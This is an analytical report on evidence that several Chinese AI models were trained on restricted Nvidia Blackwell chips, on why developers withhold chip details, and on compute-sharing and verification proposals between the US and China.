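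A separate paper, *SeedPrints* (2025), supports DePue's premise that a model's starting values leave a lasting trace. It showed that a model slightly prefers certain tokens even before training, that these preferences depend on its starting values, and that they remain measurable throughout training. The researchers used the preferences to work out which models descend from which others. They did not try to identify chips, so their work does not support DePue's results.

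DePue's team tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the models and chose those that best reproduced the patterns in the weights. They then tested each choice on weights from the same model that they had left out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, they also generated the numbers on real Blackwell chips and confirmed the match.

### The Blackwell matches

Six models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell chips:

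| Model | Released | Chips that match | Estimated size of the training run, in Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
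| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six matches may come from only five separate runs.

Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose developers had disclosed using H800s. The latest models the team could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and the team found no trace of Nvidia in the weights it checked. These results support the method, because a faulty test that reported Blackwell for every recent Chinese model would not have produced them.

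The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find some that fit by luck. Statisticians use standard deviations, or sigma, to measure how far a result is from what chance would usually produce. In *N* random tries, the best lucky result will typically be about √(2 ln *N*) sigma. For 6 trillion tries this is 7.7, in line with DePue's figure of about 8. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and no individual test that DePue reports fell below 20.

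Sigma values measure only the risk of a coincidence. They can't rule out a mistake in the reasoning, such as overlooking another kind of hardware that produces the same pattern. A better check is to test the reasoning on models whose hardware is already known. DePue found 24 such models, and his results matched the developer's account every time. Nvidia trained one of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, partly on GB200s, and it gave the same reading as Kimi K3.

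A method that was wrong one time in ten would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting 24 cases right in a row, but one that was wrong one time in five would have less than a 1 per cent chance. The 24 correct results therefore make frequent errors very unlikely, though they don't rule out occasional ones.

The team found that one other chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the same pattern. Engineers can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, which gives the same number of threads as a Blackwell chip. For V4-Flash, the team found 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips would calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Use of the MI300X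 would make little difference to the policy question, since the United States also restricts its export to China.

### Estimating the size of the runs

DePue calculated the chip numbers in the table with the standard formula for training compute, not from the fingerprints. DePue assumed that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their maximum speed for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

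Going by the *DeepSeek-V4* report, pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35 per cent of its maximum speed, a B200 does about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 3.35 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to 2,300 chips running for 60 days or 1,550 for 90, close to DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500.

The same calculation for V4-Flash gives about 640 to 860 chips, below his best estimate of 1,000 to 1,500. His full ranges are much wider, at 250 to 4,500 chips for V4-Flash and 1,000 to 8,000 for K3. Owen notes that DePue himself expressed little confidence in the size estimates. When the team applied the method to V3, it got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed, so the approach can work well when a training run fits its assumptions.

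At DePue's assumed price of $70,000 per chip, the largest of the five clusters would cost between $150 million and $200 million, and all five together would cost more than $500 million. He also suggests that the companies have probably spent billions on restricted chips in total. The model weights are not evidence for that larger figure, though it may be correct, and a company could have rented its chips instead of buying them.

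DePue's estimates for all five runs total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 15,000 to 21,000 H100s, or 2 to 3 per cent of Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute. The companies could also have done the work without smuggled chips. The Wall Street Journal report that DePue used for his price per chip described 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, and that site alone would have had enough chips for all five runs several times over.

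The estimate for V4-Pro also fits the leaked minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, which imply that the company had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026. A cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would equal 4,600 to 5,750 H100-equivalents.

### What a match does not settle

A match identifies the chip a developer used to create a model's starting values. Creating them takes very little time compared with training, and a developer could do it on one system and train the model on another. Developers normally do both on the same cluster, because moving a model with trillions of weights is an extra step with no obvious benefit. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V4 on Blackwell chips.

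The distinction matters most for Kimi K3, because accounts of its training conflict. In a July 2026 article on K3, Tencent Technology guessed that Moonshot had thousands of Hopper-equivalent chips but no large cluster of GB200s. Bloomberg's sources later said that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 H200s in Alibaba's cloud. An H200 has 132 cores, so a model started on those chips would have matched Hopper, but K3 did not.

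The simplest explanation is that these accounts were wrong or incomplete. But Moonshot could also have started K3 on a small number of GB200s or GB300s and then trained it on H200s. A single rack of 72 GB200s has more than enough memory to hold K3's weights.

The disputed B300 servers in China don't explain the match with K3 either, because a B300 has 148 cores and K3 matches a chip with 152. They might explain why a small part of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, matches the B200 or B300. Most of that model consists of older weights that match Hopper. The K3 result is consistent with White House adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, but it would also be consistent with the use of GB300s anywhere else.

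As DePue states, the weights contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or when they were bought, so they can't show whether anyone broke US law. GB200s and GB300s are usually installed in racks of 72 linked chips, which are harder to move unnoticed than an eight-chip server. This makes it slightly more plausible that the models matching these chips were trained in a data centre abroad.

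The method also can't settle the older argument over whether DeepSeek used H800s for DeepSeek-V3, as it stated, or secretly used H100s. The H800 and the SXM version of the H100 have the same number of cores, so the Hopper reading fits both claims equally well. Outsiders also can't apply the method to models whose weights are private, so they can't use it to check the other models a company runs or to count its chips.

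### Replies and replication

The companies have not publicly explained the matches. DeepSeek also did not respond when The Information reported in December 2025 that it was building its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The match with V4 makes it much more plausible that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but does not show whether the chips were smuggled. It also fits the theory that DeepSeek stopped naming its chips because it had begun to use restricted ones.

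Some press coverage went further than the evidence. TechCrunch reported that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips, but, as Owen points out, DePue claimed only that the patterns support that conclusion.

As of early December 2026, no independent group is known to have repeated the analysis. Doing so should be fairly easy once someone has published a seed and a thread layout, because finding them is the hard part. Others can then generate the same starting numbers and compare them with the freely downloadable weights. A developer that thinks DePue is wrong could respond by naming the chips it used and publishing the original starting values.

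## Cases in which the explanations predict different behaviour

When a Chinese developer says nothing about its chips, its silence usually fits fear of sanctions, commercial secrecy and state secrecy about equally well. The explanations do differ over certain kinds of chip, and over who is asking:

| Situation | Fear of sanctions | Commercial secrecy | State secrecy or political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
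| Foreign chips sold lawfully | Developers name them | Developers may name the type but hide the total | Developers play them down |
| Restricted foreign chips | Developers hide type, source and location | Same as for lawful chips | Same as for lawful chips |
| Domestic chips | Developers name them, unless this endangers the maker | Same as for foreign chips | Developers advertise them if officials allow it |
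| Questions from investors or regulators | Developers stay vague about type and source, even in private | Developers answer in confidence | Developers need official approval to answer |

These are only tendencies. A company may have all three motives, and someone determined to defend one of the explanations can make it fit almost any outcome. The most useful cases for comparing the explanations are those in which little changed except the chip.

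### One developer, two generations of chip

DeepSeek named H800s for V3 and R1 but did not name the pre-training chip for V4, whose weights match Blackwell. Moonshot's disclosures seem to have changed in the same way over a shorter period. According to Unemployment Labs, Moonshot disclosed using H800s for Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). The group notes no disclosure for Kimi K3, which came out six months later and matches Blackwell.

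| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | Chip named | First model matching Blackwell | Chip named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | H800 | V4, April 2026 | None for pre-training |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | H800 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None noted |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | None noted | M3, June 2026 | None noted |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | None noted | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | None noted |

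"None noted" means that Unemployment Labs mentions no disclosure. The developer may still have made one somewhere.

The first two rows support the explanation that companies don't disclose their chips because they fear sanctions. Both companies named a chip they could have bought lawfully, and both apparently stopped naming their chips when they moved to one that needs a US licence.

State secrecy explains this case less well. Chinese regulators had begun to discourage Nvidia purchases well before January 2026, yet Moonshot still named Nvidia hardware for K2.5. Political direction can explain the later silence only if something changed in the first half of 2026. Travel limits on AI staff did spread to private companies in those months, so this explanation remains possible.

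Commercial secrecy does not easily explain why DeepSeek still publishes so much about hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip designers to leave more headroom in the power supply, and says that links between chips need one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. It also notes that existing hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can do this mixed multiplication directly and Hopper chips can't, so the remark may reflect experience with Blackwell, though anyone could learn the same thing from Nvidia's documentation. Since DeepSeek publishes this much detail but omits the name of its training chip, it probably has a specific reason for withholding the name.

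The best alternative explanation is that both companies had more to protect by 2026. Cunningham's article puts Moonshot's latest funding round at $3.5 billion, with a valuation of $35 billion, and mentions talks about another round before a stock-market listing. Companies of that size tend to have lawyers review their technical reports.

MiniMax and Ant Group could help separate these readings, because each moved from Hopper to Blackwell within about two months. Their businesses and the political climate can't have changed much in that time. If they named no chip for either model, their silence looks more like a standing habit of secrecy than a reaction to Blackwell. But a Hopper match covers the restricted H100 as well as the H800, so they may have had a reason to hide the chip both times.

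Records of how Ant and MiniMax obtained their Hopper chips would show whether the hardware they didn't disclose was lawfully obtained. For DeepSeek, the best evidence would be an early draft of the V4 report that still mentions the training cluster, along with a note of who removed the mention and why.

### Domestic chips from an unnamed maker

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company's description of a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster". The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* points out that Meituan did not name the chip's maker.

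Sources disagree about whether Meituan itself gave the figure of 50,000. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, states that Meituan's official material gives no total and that the figure comes from Chinese media and online inference. The direct quotation in The Next Web is better evidence that the company did give the figure, perhaps in its announcement rather than its technical documents.

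Meituan revealed enough for outsiders to guess the maker. It said that its accelerators had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that this rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and points to the older Ascend 910B or something similar, with 64. xyzlabs describes an online consensus that favours the 910C, partly because each of its two dies (separate pieces of silicon inside the package) has 64 gigabytes. The 910C would fit Meituan's statement if the company counted each die as one accelerator, in which case the cluster would hold only about 25,000 complete chips.

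The cluster's layout also points to Huawei. Meituan grouped its machines into "superpods" of up to 48. At eight chips per machine, a full superpod holds 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system.

If Huawei made the chips Meituan used, leaving out its name hid little from analysts. But it avoided an admission, which mattered after BIS's warning about Ascend chips because a company's own statement is a stronger basis for a penalty than a newsletter's inference. Zhipu, which Ríos and colleagues found had named Ascend, was already on the Entity List, so it had already suffered the penalty that Meituan could still hope to avoid.

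This supports the explanation that developers fear sanctions, though the comparison covers only two companies. It also complicates the prediction that developers will name domestic chips because doing so is safe. Naming a Chinese chip can be risky if its maker is under US sanctions or depends on foreign factories and equipment.

Commercial secrecy predicts nearly the opposite of what Meituan did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it named the types of chip but not the quantities, whereas Meituan gave the quantity but not the type. Cunningham notes that Meituan also did not disclose how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or how much time it lost to failures. Commercial secrecy does account for these omissions, because a rival could use the figures to calculate the cost of the run.

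LongCat-2.0 probably took a lot of chip time to train. It has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, almost the same as V4-Pro's. Cunningham estimates that this required about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on the whole cluster. That is 41 million chip-hours, about six times the 6.7 million that V4-Pro would have needed on H100s. Cunningham assumed that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, a rate Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, so the real figure could be quite different.

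A strict policy of state secrecy is hard to reconcile with the announcement, because such a policy would cover a cluster of 50,000 chips. A wish to show self-reliance explains the publicity well, but it doesn't explain why Meituan didn't name the maker, unless officials or the maker wanted to hide how many chips the maker could produce. The supplier's contract may also have required Meituan not to name it. There is evidently no general ban on naming Huawei's products, since *SLAI T-Rex* has "Ascend SuperPOD" in its title.

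A count of which developers name Huawei, split by whether they were already on the Entity List, would help to decide between these readings. So would the supply contract, which would show whether Meituan was free to name the maker.

### What investors and regulators hear

A company seeking investment has to answer questions it can ignore in a technical report. According to the leaked accounts of DeepSeek's investor meeting, Liang gave figures that DeepSeek had not published for its total computing power and its allocation of Huawei chips.

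If the accounts are genuine, the disclosure is what commercial secrecy predicts, because a company needs to tell investors how much compute it has while keeping the figure from competitors. The disclosure also makes state secrecy a less likely explanation, since a founder who thought officials considered the total secret would be unlikely to share it with dozens of people in an online meeting.

The way Liang reportedly described the chips gives some support to the explanation that DeepSeek feared sanctions. Cunningham notes that Liang named Huawei's Ascend 950 series, while the minutes give the overall total only in H-series equivalents, which doesn't identify the type of chip. A founder who had restricted chips would have reason to talk this way. But Liang also converted the Huawei chips into Nvidia B-series equivalents, so he may have been using convenient units. The full recording would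 show whether an investor asked which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had, and what Liang answered.

Chipmakers have the opposite incentive, because investors like to see large shipments. Biren, a Shanghai company that has been on the Entity List since 2023, has disclosed more than 10,000 deployed GPUs, according to Cunningham. Another Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. For Cambricon, which is larger, Cunningham gives only an estimate of 142,000 accelerators in 2025. Totals like these are hard to reconcile with a general rule that compute figures are secret. But they don't show who bought the chips, which is what US officials would most like to know.

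Regulators have also received information about Chinese customers, since BIS could not have licensed H200 sales without it. Developers and cloud companies seem able to tell a foreign government about lawful purchases when they get chips in return, with or without Beijing's permission.

Stock-market prospectuses allow a more direct test, because a company can be liable for false statements in them. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Applicants there normally report what share of their purchases came from their five largest suppliers, but they may call a supplier "Supplier A" instead of naming it. An investor can therefore learn how much a developer depends on one cloud company without learning which company it is or what chips it uses.

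The mainland exchanges let an applicant leave out state secrets and trade secrets if it can justify the omission, and they publish many of their questions to applicants along with the answers. The justification matters more for this dispute than the missing name. A chipmaker that withholds a customer's identity as a state secret supports a different explanation from a developer that withholds its supplier's prices as a trade secret. If an applicant reported that a supplier had asked for anonymity because of US export controls, that would be the clearest documentary support yet for the explanation that companies fear sanctions. However, applicants choose their own justification, and they have reason to cite trade secrets rather than a possible breach of US law.

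If DeepSeek files a prospectus, its lawyers will have to choose their wording knowing that US officials will read it.

### Supercomputers built on Chinese processors

TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. Operators enter their machines voluntarily by running a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers. Chinese machines once led the ranking regularly, but the best ones later disappeared from it.

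This is a good test because China's fastest machines used Chinese processors, so their owners had no smuggled Nvidia chips to hide. Most of the machines also belonged to public research centres, which have less reason than private companies to hide their costs from competitors.

| Date | US action | Chinese supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Lists five supercomputer developers, including Sugon | Officials reportedly withhold Sugon's newest machines |
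| March 2021 | | Two machines with Chinese processors reportedly exceed one exaflop (1 EFLOPS) |
| April 2021 | Lists seven more organisations | |
| November 2021 | | Neither machine appears in the ranking |
| June 2026 | | LineShine, in Shenzhen, enters in first place |

Sources disagree about when China stopped entering its machines in the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts it in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it around 2021 for the fastest systems. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, the last time before LineShine that a Chinese machine came first. China probably began to hold back its best machines in 2019 and went on entering lesser ones for some years.

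The earliest account of the reasons is from June 2019. The South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* cites people familiar with the decision, who said officials had withheld new machines capable of more than 200 petaflops (0.2 exaflops) to avoid making trade tensions worse. The top machine in that month's ranking reached 148.6 petaflops. Withholding the new machines didn't help much, since the United States put Sugon, which develops them, on the Entity List within days of the ranking.

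The two machines of March 2021 would have been the first in the world to pass one exaflop. In April 2021, a contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that there was displeasure that so much engineering would go unrecognised. This suggests that somebody above the engineers decided not to publicise the machines. The Next Platform thought this decision was made early, perhaps even before the tests.

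The next US listings, in April 2021, included the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen and the processor designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). The Federal Register (2021) notice set a presumption of denial for licences. If the decision to stay silent came before these listings, they can't have caused it, but the 2019 listings could have.

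Later accounts agree about the motive. An unnamed scientist involved in the work blamed "trade frictions" in South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* (2022) and said that submissions had "halted indefinitely". TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra said that Chinese colleagues had told him they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the state-run Global Times, argued that companies that do well in the ranking risk a US blacklisting. The editorial states the sanctions explanation unusually openly, although the newspaper also had a political interest in blaming Washington.

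These accounts support both state direction and fear of sanctions as explanations, because officials seem to have made the decision and fear of the United States seems to have been their reason. Both explanations could also be right for AI chips, for example if a regulator told DeepSeek to leave its chip out of the V4 report to avoid provoking Washington.

The fear also extended beyond exposing an illegal purchase. Running a Chinese processor is not by itself evidence of smuggling, but a record-breaking machine attracts attention, and the United States can respond by cutting off the processor's designers from the factories and software they depend on. A Chinese AI developer might hide a large cluster of lawful chips for the same reason. This weakens the prediction that developers who fear sanctions will name their lawful chips, which makes the explanation harder to disprove.

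Commercial secrecy poorly explains the behaviour of public laboratories that had competed openly for years, but it is still the right default explanation for companies. Reuters notes that most large American cloud companies don't enter the ranking either, even though xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than the leading US government machine in 2025. Absence from the ranking is therefore not by itself a sign of sanctions trouble.

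The Next Platform's sources suspected that pride was another motive. A faster American machine, Frontier, was due within months, and China may not have wanted to take first place only to lose it almost at once. Pride might explain the decision in 2021, but it doesn't easily explain why the machines stayed off the list for years, or why China's own top-100 ranking also left them out, as insideHPC reports. Tom's Hardware adds that the domestic list described its top machine without giving its name or operator.

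The Shenzhen and Wuxi centres offer a sharper comparison, because the United States listed both on the same day in 2021 and each had little more to lose from sanctions. Shenzhen entered LineShine in the supercomputer rankings in 2026, while Wuxi's exaflop system has still not appeared. According to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, Dongarra was told that LineShine had no government funding and that its designers therefore felt free to enter it. If that is true, permission mattered more than exposure to sanctions, which favours state direction as the explanation. But the claim is second-hand, and it would be a little odd for a 42-megawatt machine at a national centre to have no government funding.

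Officials may simply have decided that LineShine was good publicity. It uses no American chips, and it isn't especially valuable for AI. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives its maximum speed as 11 exaflops with 16-bit numbers, equal to about 11,000 H100s or 0.4 per cent of China's official total for intelligent computing in September. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it came fourth on a test closer to AI work.

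Dongarra's report describes the machine's processors, memory, network and power use at length but omits the processor's manufacturer and production process. Meituan's omission was similar, and the most likely reason is the same. The manufacturer is the part of the project that new US restrictions could still hurt. After the ranking came out, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called for tighter controls on making such processors for China.

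LineShine may be an exception. In November 2026 TOP500 reported no other big new system from China. If Wuxi enters its machine too, the old restriction has probably ended. If it does not, the best evidence would be the instruction that Dongarra's colleagues referred to when they said they were not permitted to submit. The important details would be who issued it, what reason it gave, and whether it also covers the data centres that train AI models.

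## How exchanging information about compute could build confidence between rivals

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A cautious American official would plan for the higher number, Chinese officials would respond to the resulting build-up, and both countries could enter a race because of chips that don't exist. A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces this kind of uncertainty, such as exchanging data or giving notice of an activity. The idea became popular during the Cold War, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley.

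### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is an agreement on conventional forces among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States and Russia. Its current version dates from 2011 and has four main parts:

- Each December, states tell one another where their army and air force units are, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they have.
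- A state gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invites observers if there will be 13,000 troops.
- A state that notices unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other side has 48 hours to reply.
- Each state accepts up to three inspections a year.

The agreement doesn't limit how many troops or tanks anyone may have. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each. It also included a secret exchange of data on where the weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to a review of precedents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

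Limits need stricter checking than exchanges of information. A side that keeps to a limit is worse off if its rival hides 100 missiles. In an exchange of information, each side gives up only some secrecy, so even fairly rough data can be worth having.

States have also found ways around the Vienna Document. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the number that requires observers, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the agreement to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not reply, which was a warning even though the procedure did not prevent the invasion.

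Governments could similarly exchange yearly totals of their compute by site and type of chip, give notice of their largest training runs, and ask about a big new data centre whose purpose they didn't know. Both countries would remain free to buy more chips.

### Why researchers chose compute

Chips are easier to count than the other things a developer needs, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, and electricity has many other uses. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is hard without large purchases, a suitable building and a lot of power.

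Inspectors could start counting advanced chips at a handful of factories, because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

This argument is weaker for China than for the world as a whole. Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories for its Ascend chips, so foreign governments would need Beijing's help to count them there. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a chip, since Meituan may have counted each piece of silicon separately. START's negotiators faced a similar problem with bombers and agreed to count a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

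Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and what a model can do. If the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reports for Kimi K3 also applies to smaller models, the company could now match K2 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 3.0 × 10²⁴. A rule requiring notice of every training run above 2 × 10²⁴ operations would then have covered K2 but not an equally capable model trained today. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips, and training methods that need less communication between chips, let developers do the same work at smaller or more scattered sites.

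Improving algorithms are a serious problem for a fixed limit on training compute, because governments would have to keep lowering it. They are less of a problem for an exchange of information about total chip stocks. A developer with 100,000 chips can use a better algorithm just as well as one with 2,000, so the size of the stock still matters. Similarly, states want to know how many tanks their neighbours have, even though the number doesn't show how well an army fights.

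### What the proposals would have countries declare

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early and detailed scheme in which developers would declare their chips and keep a "training transcript" of each large run, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Developers would be accountable to their own government or, under an international agreement, to another government or an international body. The scheme is mostly about enforcing rules on training, but Shavit also suggested that competitors could report large runs to one another as a confidence-building measure.

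Later proposals differ mainly in how much they ask countries to reveal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe two registers that a central regulator would hold, one listing who owns chips and where they are, and the other listing data centres. They think governments could set up either in less than a year. They suggest that if the technology for remote checks isn't ready, inspectors can often make up for it by visiting data centres.

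*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that national AI safety institutes start by sharing limited information, such as the date on which a company plans to begin a training run. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would later compare companies' publications with the rules, try out remote monitoring and eventually audit data centres. The IAEA's own safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors. However, the network of institutes named in the proposal doesn't include China. The proposal relies on international AI summits, which China has attended, to bring it in.

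*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what large clusters are doing. A developer would declare the models, data and code behind any work that used thousands of chips for several months. The declaration would go to a government or a third party, preferably through technology that kept the contents confidential. The paper also lists a simpler rule requiring developers to publicly disclose every leading model and the compute that went into it.

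The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. Within 120 days, each country would give a joint technical body a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they were connected. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, each with a veto.

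This register could work as a confidence-building measure on its own, but in the draft it supports a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that much compute and V4-Pro nearly ten times, so China would have to accept that its companies could not train another model with as much compute as those they have already released. The register's threshold is also so low that a single rack of 72 GB200s is well above it, and the two governments would have to exchange data on a huge number of sites. An exchange limited to clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be much easier to negotiate.

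| Proposal | What countries or companies declare | Who receives it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips and records of large runs | A government or international body | Records stored by the chips, inspection of a sample |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip owners, chip locations and data centres | A central regulator | Inspections, with technical checks later |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Plans for large runs and safety results | National institutes, later an international agency | Comparison of documents, later audits |
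| Baker and colleagues | Work done on large clusters | A government or third party, or the public | Chip features, sensors, staff and intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | A joint technical body | Inspections and tracking of chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included a register of chip locations and seven included on-site inspectors, but only five required countries or companies to report how they used their compute.

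### Tracing chips through the supply chain

Verification means checking a declaration without having to trust whoever made it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated the methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They had US export controls in mind, but note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

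| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspecting the site | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Asking owners to send in random chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring signal delay | New | High | Not invasive |

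An auditor checks documents by picking a random sample of chips and following each one through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs to the data centre. This works best when the manufacturer sells directly to the user, but many chips pass through distributors and small resellers. A smuggler can also forge papers or hide behind shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks would catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication.

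A shared register of chips would make forgery harder because a serial number listed at two sites would raise questions. But it would need records from before the agreement, and Chinese companies that bought smuggled chips would have to admit having them. Foreign auditors would have only China's own records for chips made in Chinese factories.

### Inspecting data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list, but reading labels is not enough. US prosecutors allege that people in the Supermicro smuggling case put copied serial-number stickers on dummy servers to stand in for real servers that had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming in advance who will attend, checking that the equipment works, and looking for signs of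 tampering on the labels. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it identify itself with the secret cryptographic key inside it.

If a country doesn't want inspectors in its data centres, it could send them randomly chosen chips instead. For US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver a chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip that had been moved to another country. Between rivals, the chips would probably have to go to a neutral site, as Shavit suggested. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one American cluster of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

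### US end-use checks in China

The United States already inspects some exported goods in China through end-use checks. BIS staff choose a shipment using shipping records, licences and intelligence. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. BIS rates each check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check is unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, for example because the buyer didn't cooperate.

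These end-use checks need Beijing's cooperation, which has varied a great deal. Former BIS officials have accused China's commerce ministry of obstructing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Before October 2022, Beijing had not allowed a check for more than two years. BIS then announced that it could add a company to the Entity List if it could not complete a check within 60 days. In the following year, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). In September 2024, a senior US enforcement official was still praising the improvement (The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers*, 2024).

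An audit by the department's inspector general gives yearly figures for China and Hong Kong together (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026)):

| US fiscal year | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 seem to contradict the claim that Beijing allowed no checks, probably because BIS was still visiting companies in Hong Kong. The totals also include checks that BIS approved but never carried out.

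The five-year total of 642 checks is about one for every 14,600 exports. The auditors found that BIS had never conducted 23 of the checks and had left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases it had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Managers didn't notice until the audit, partly because their computer system couldn't send reminders. The audit covers all kinds of goods, so it doesn't show how often BIS checked AI chips.

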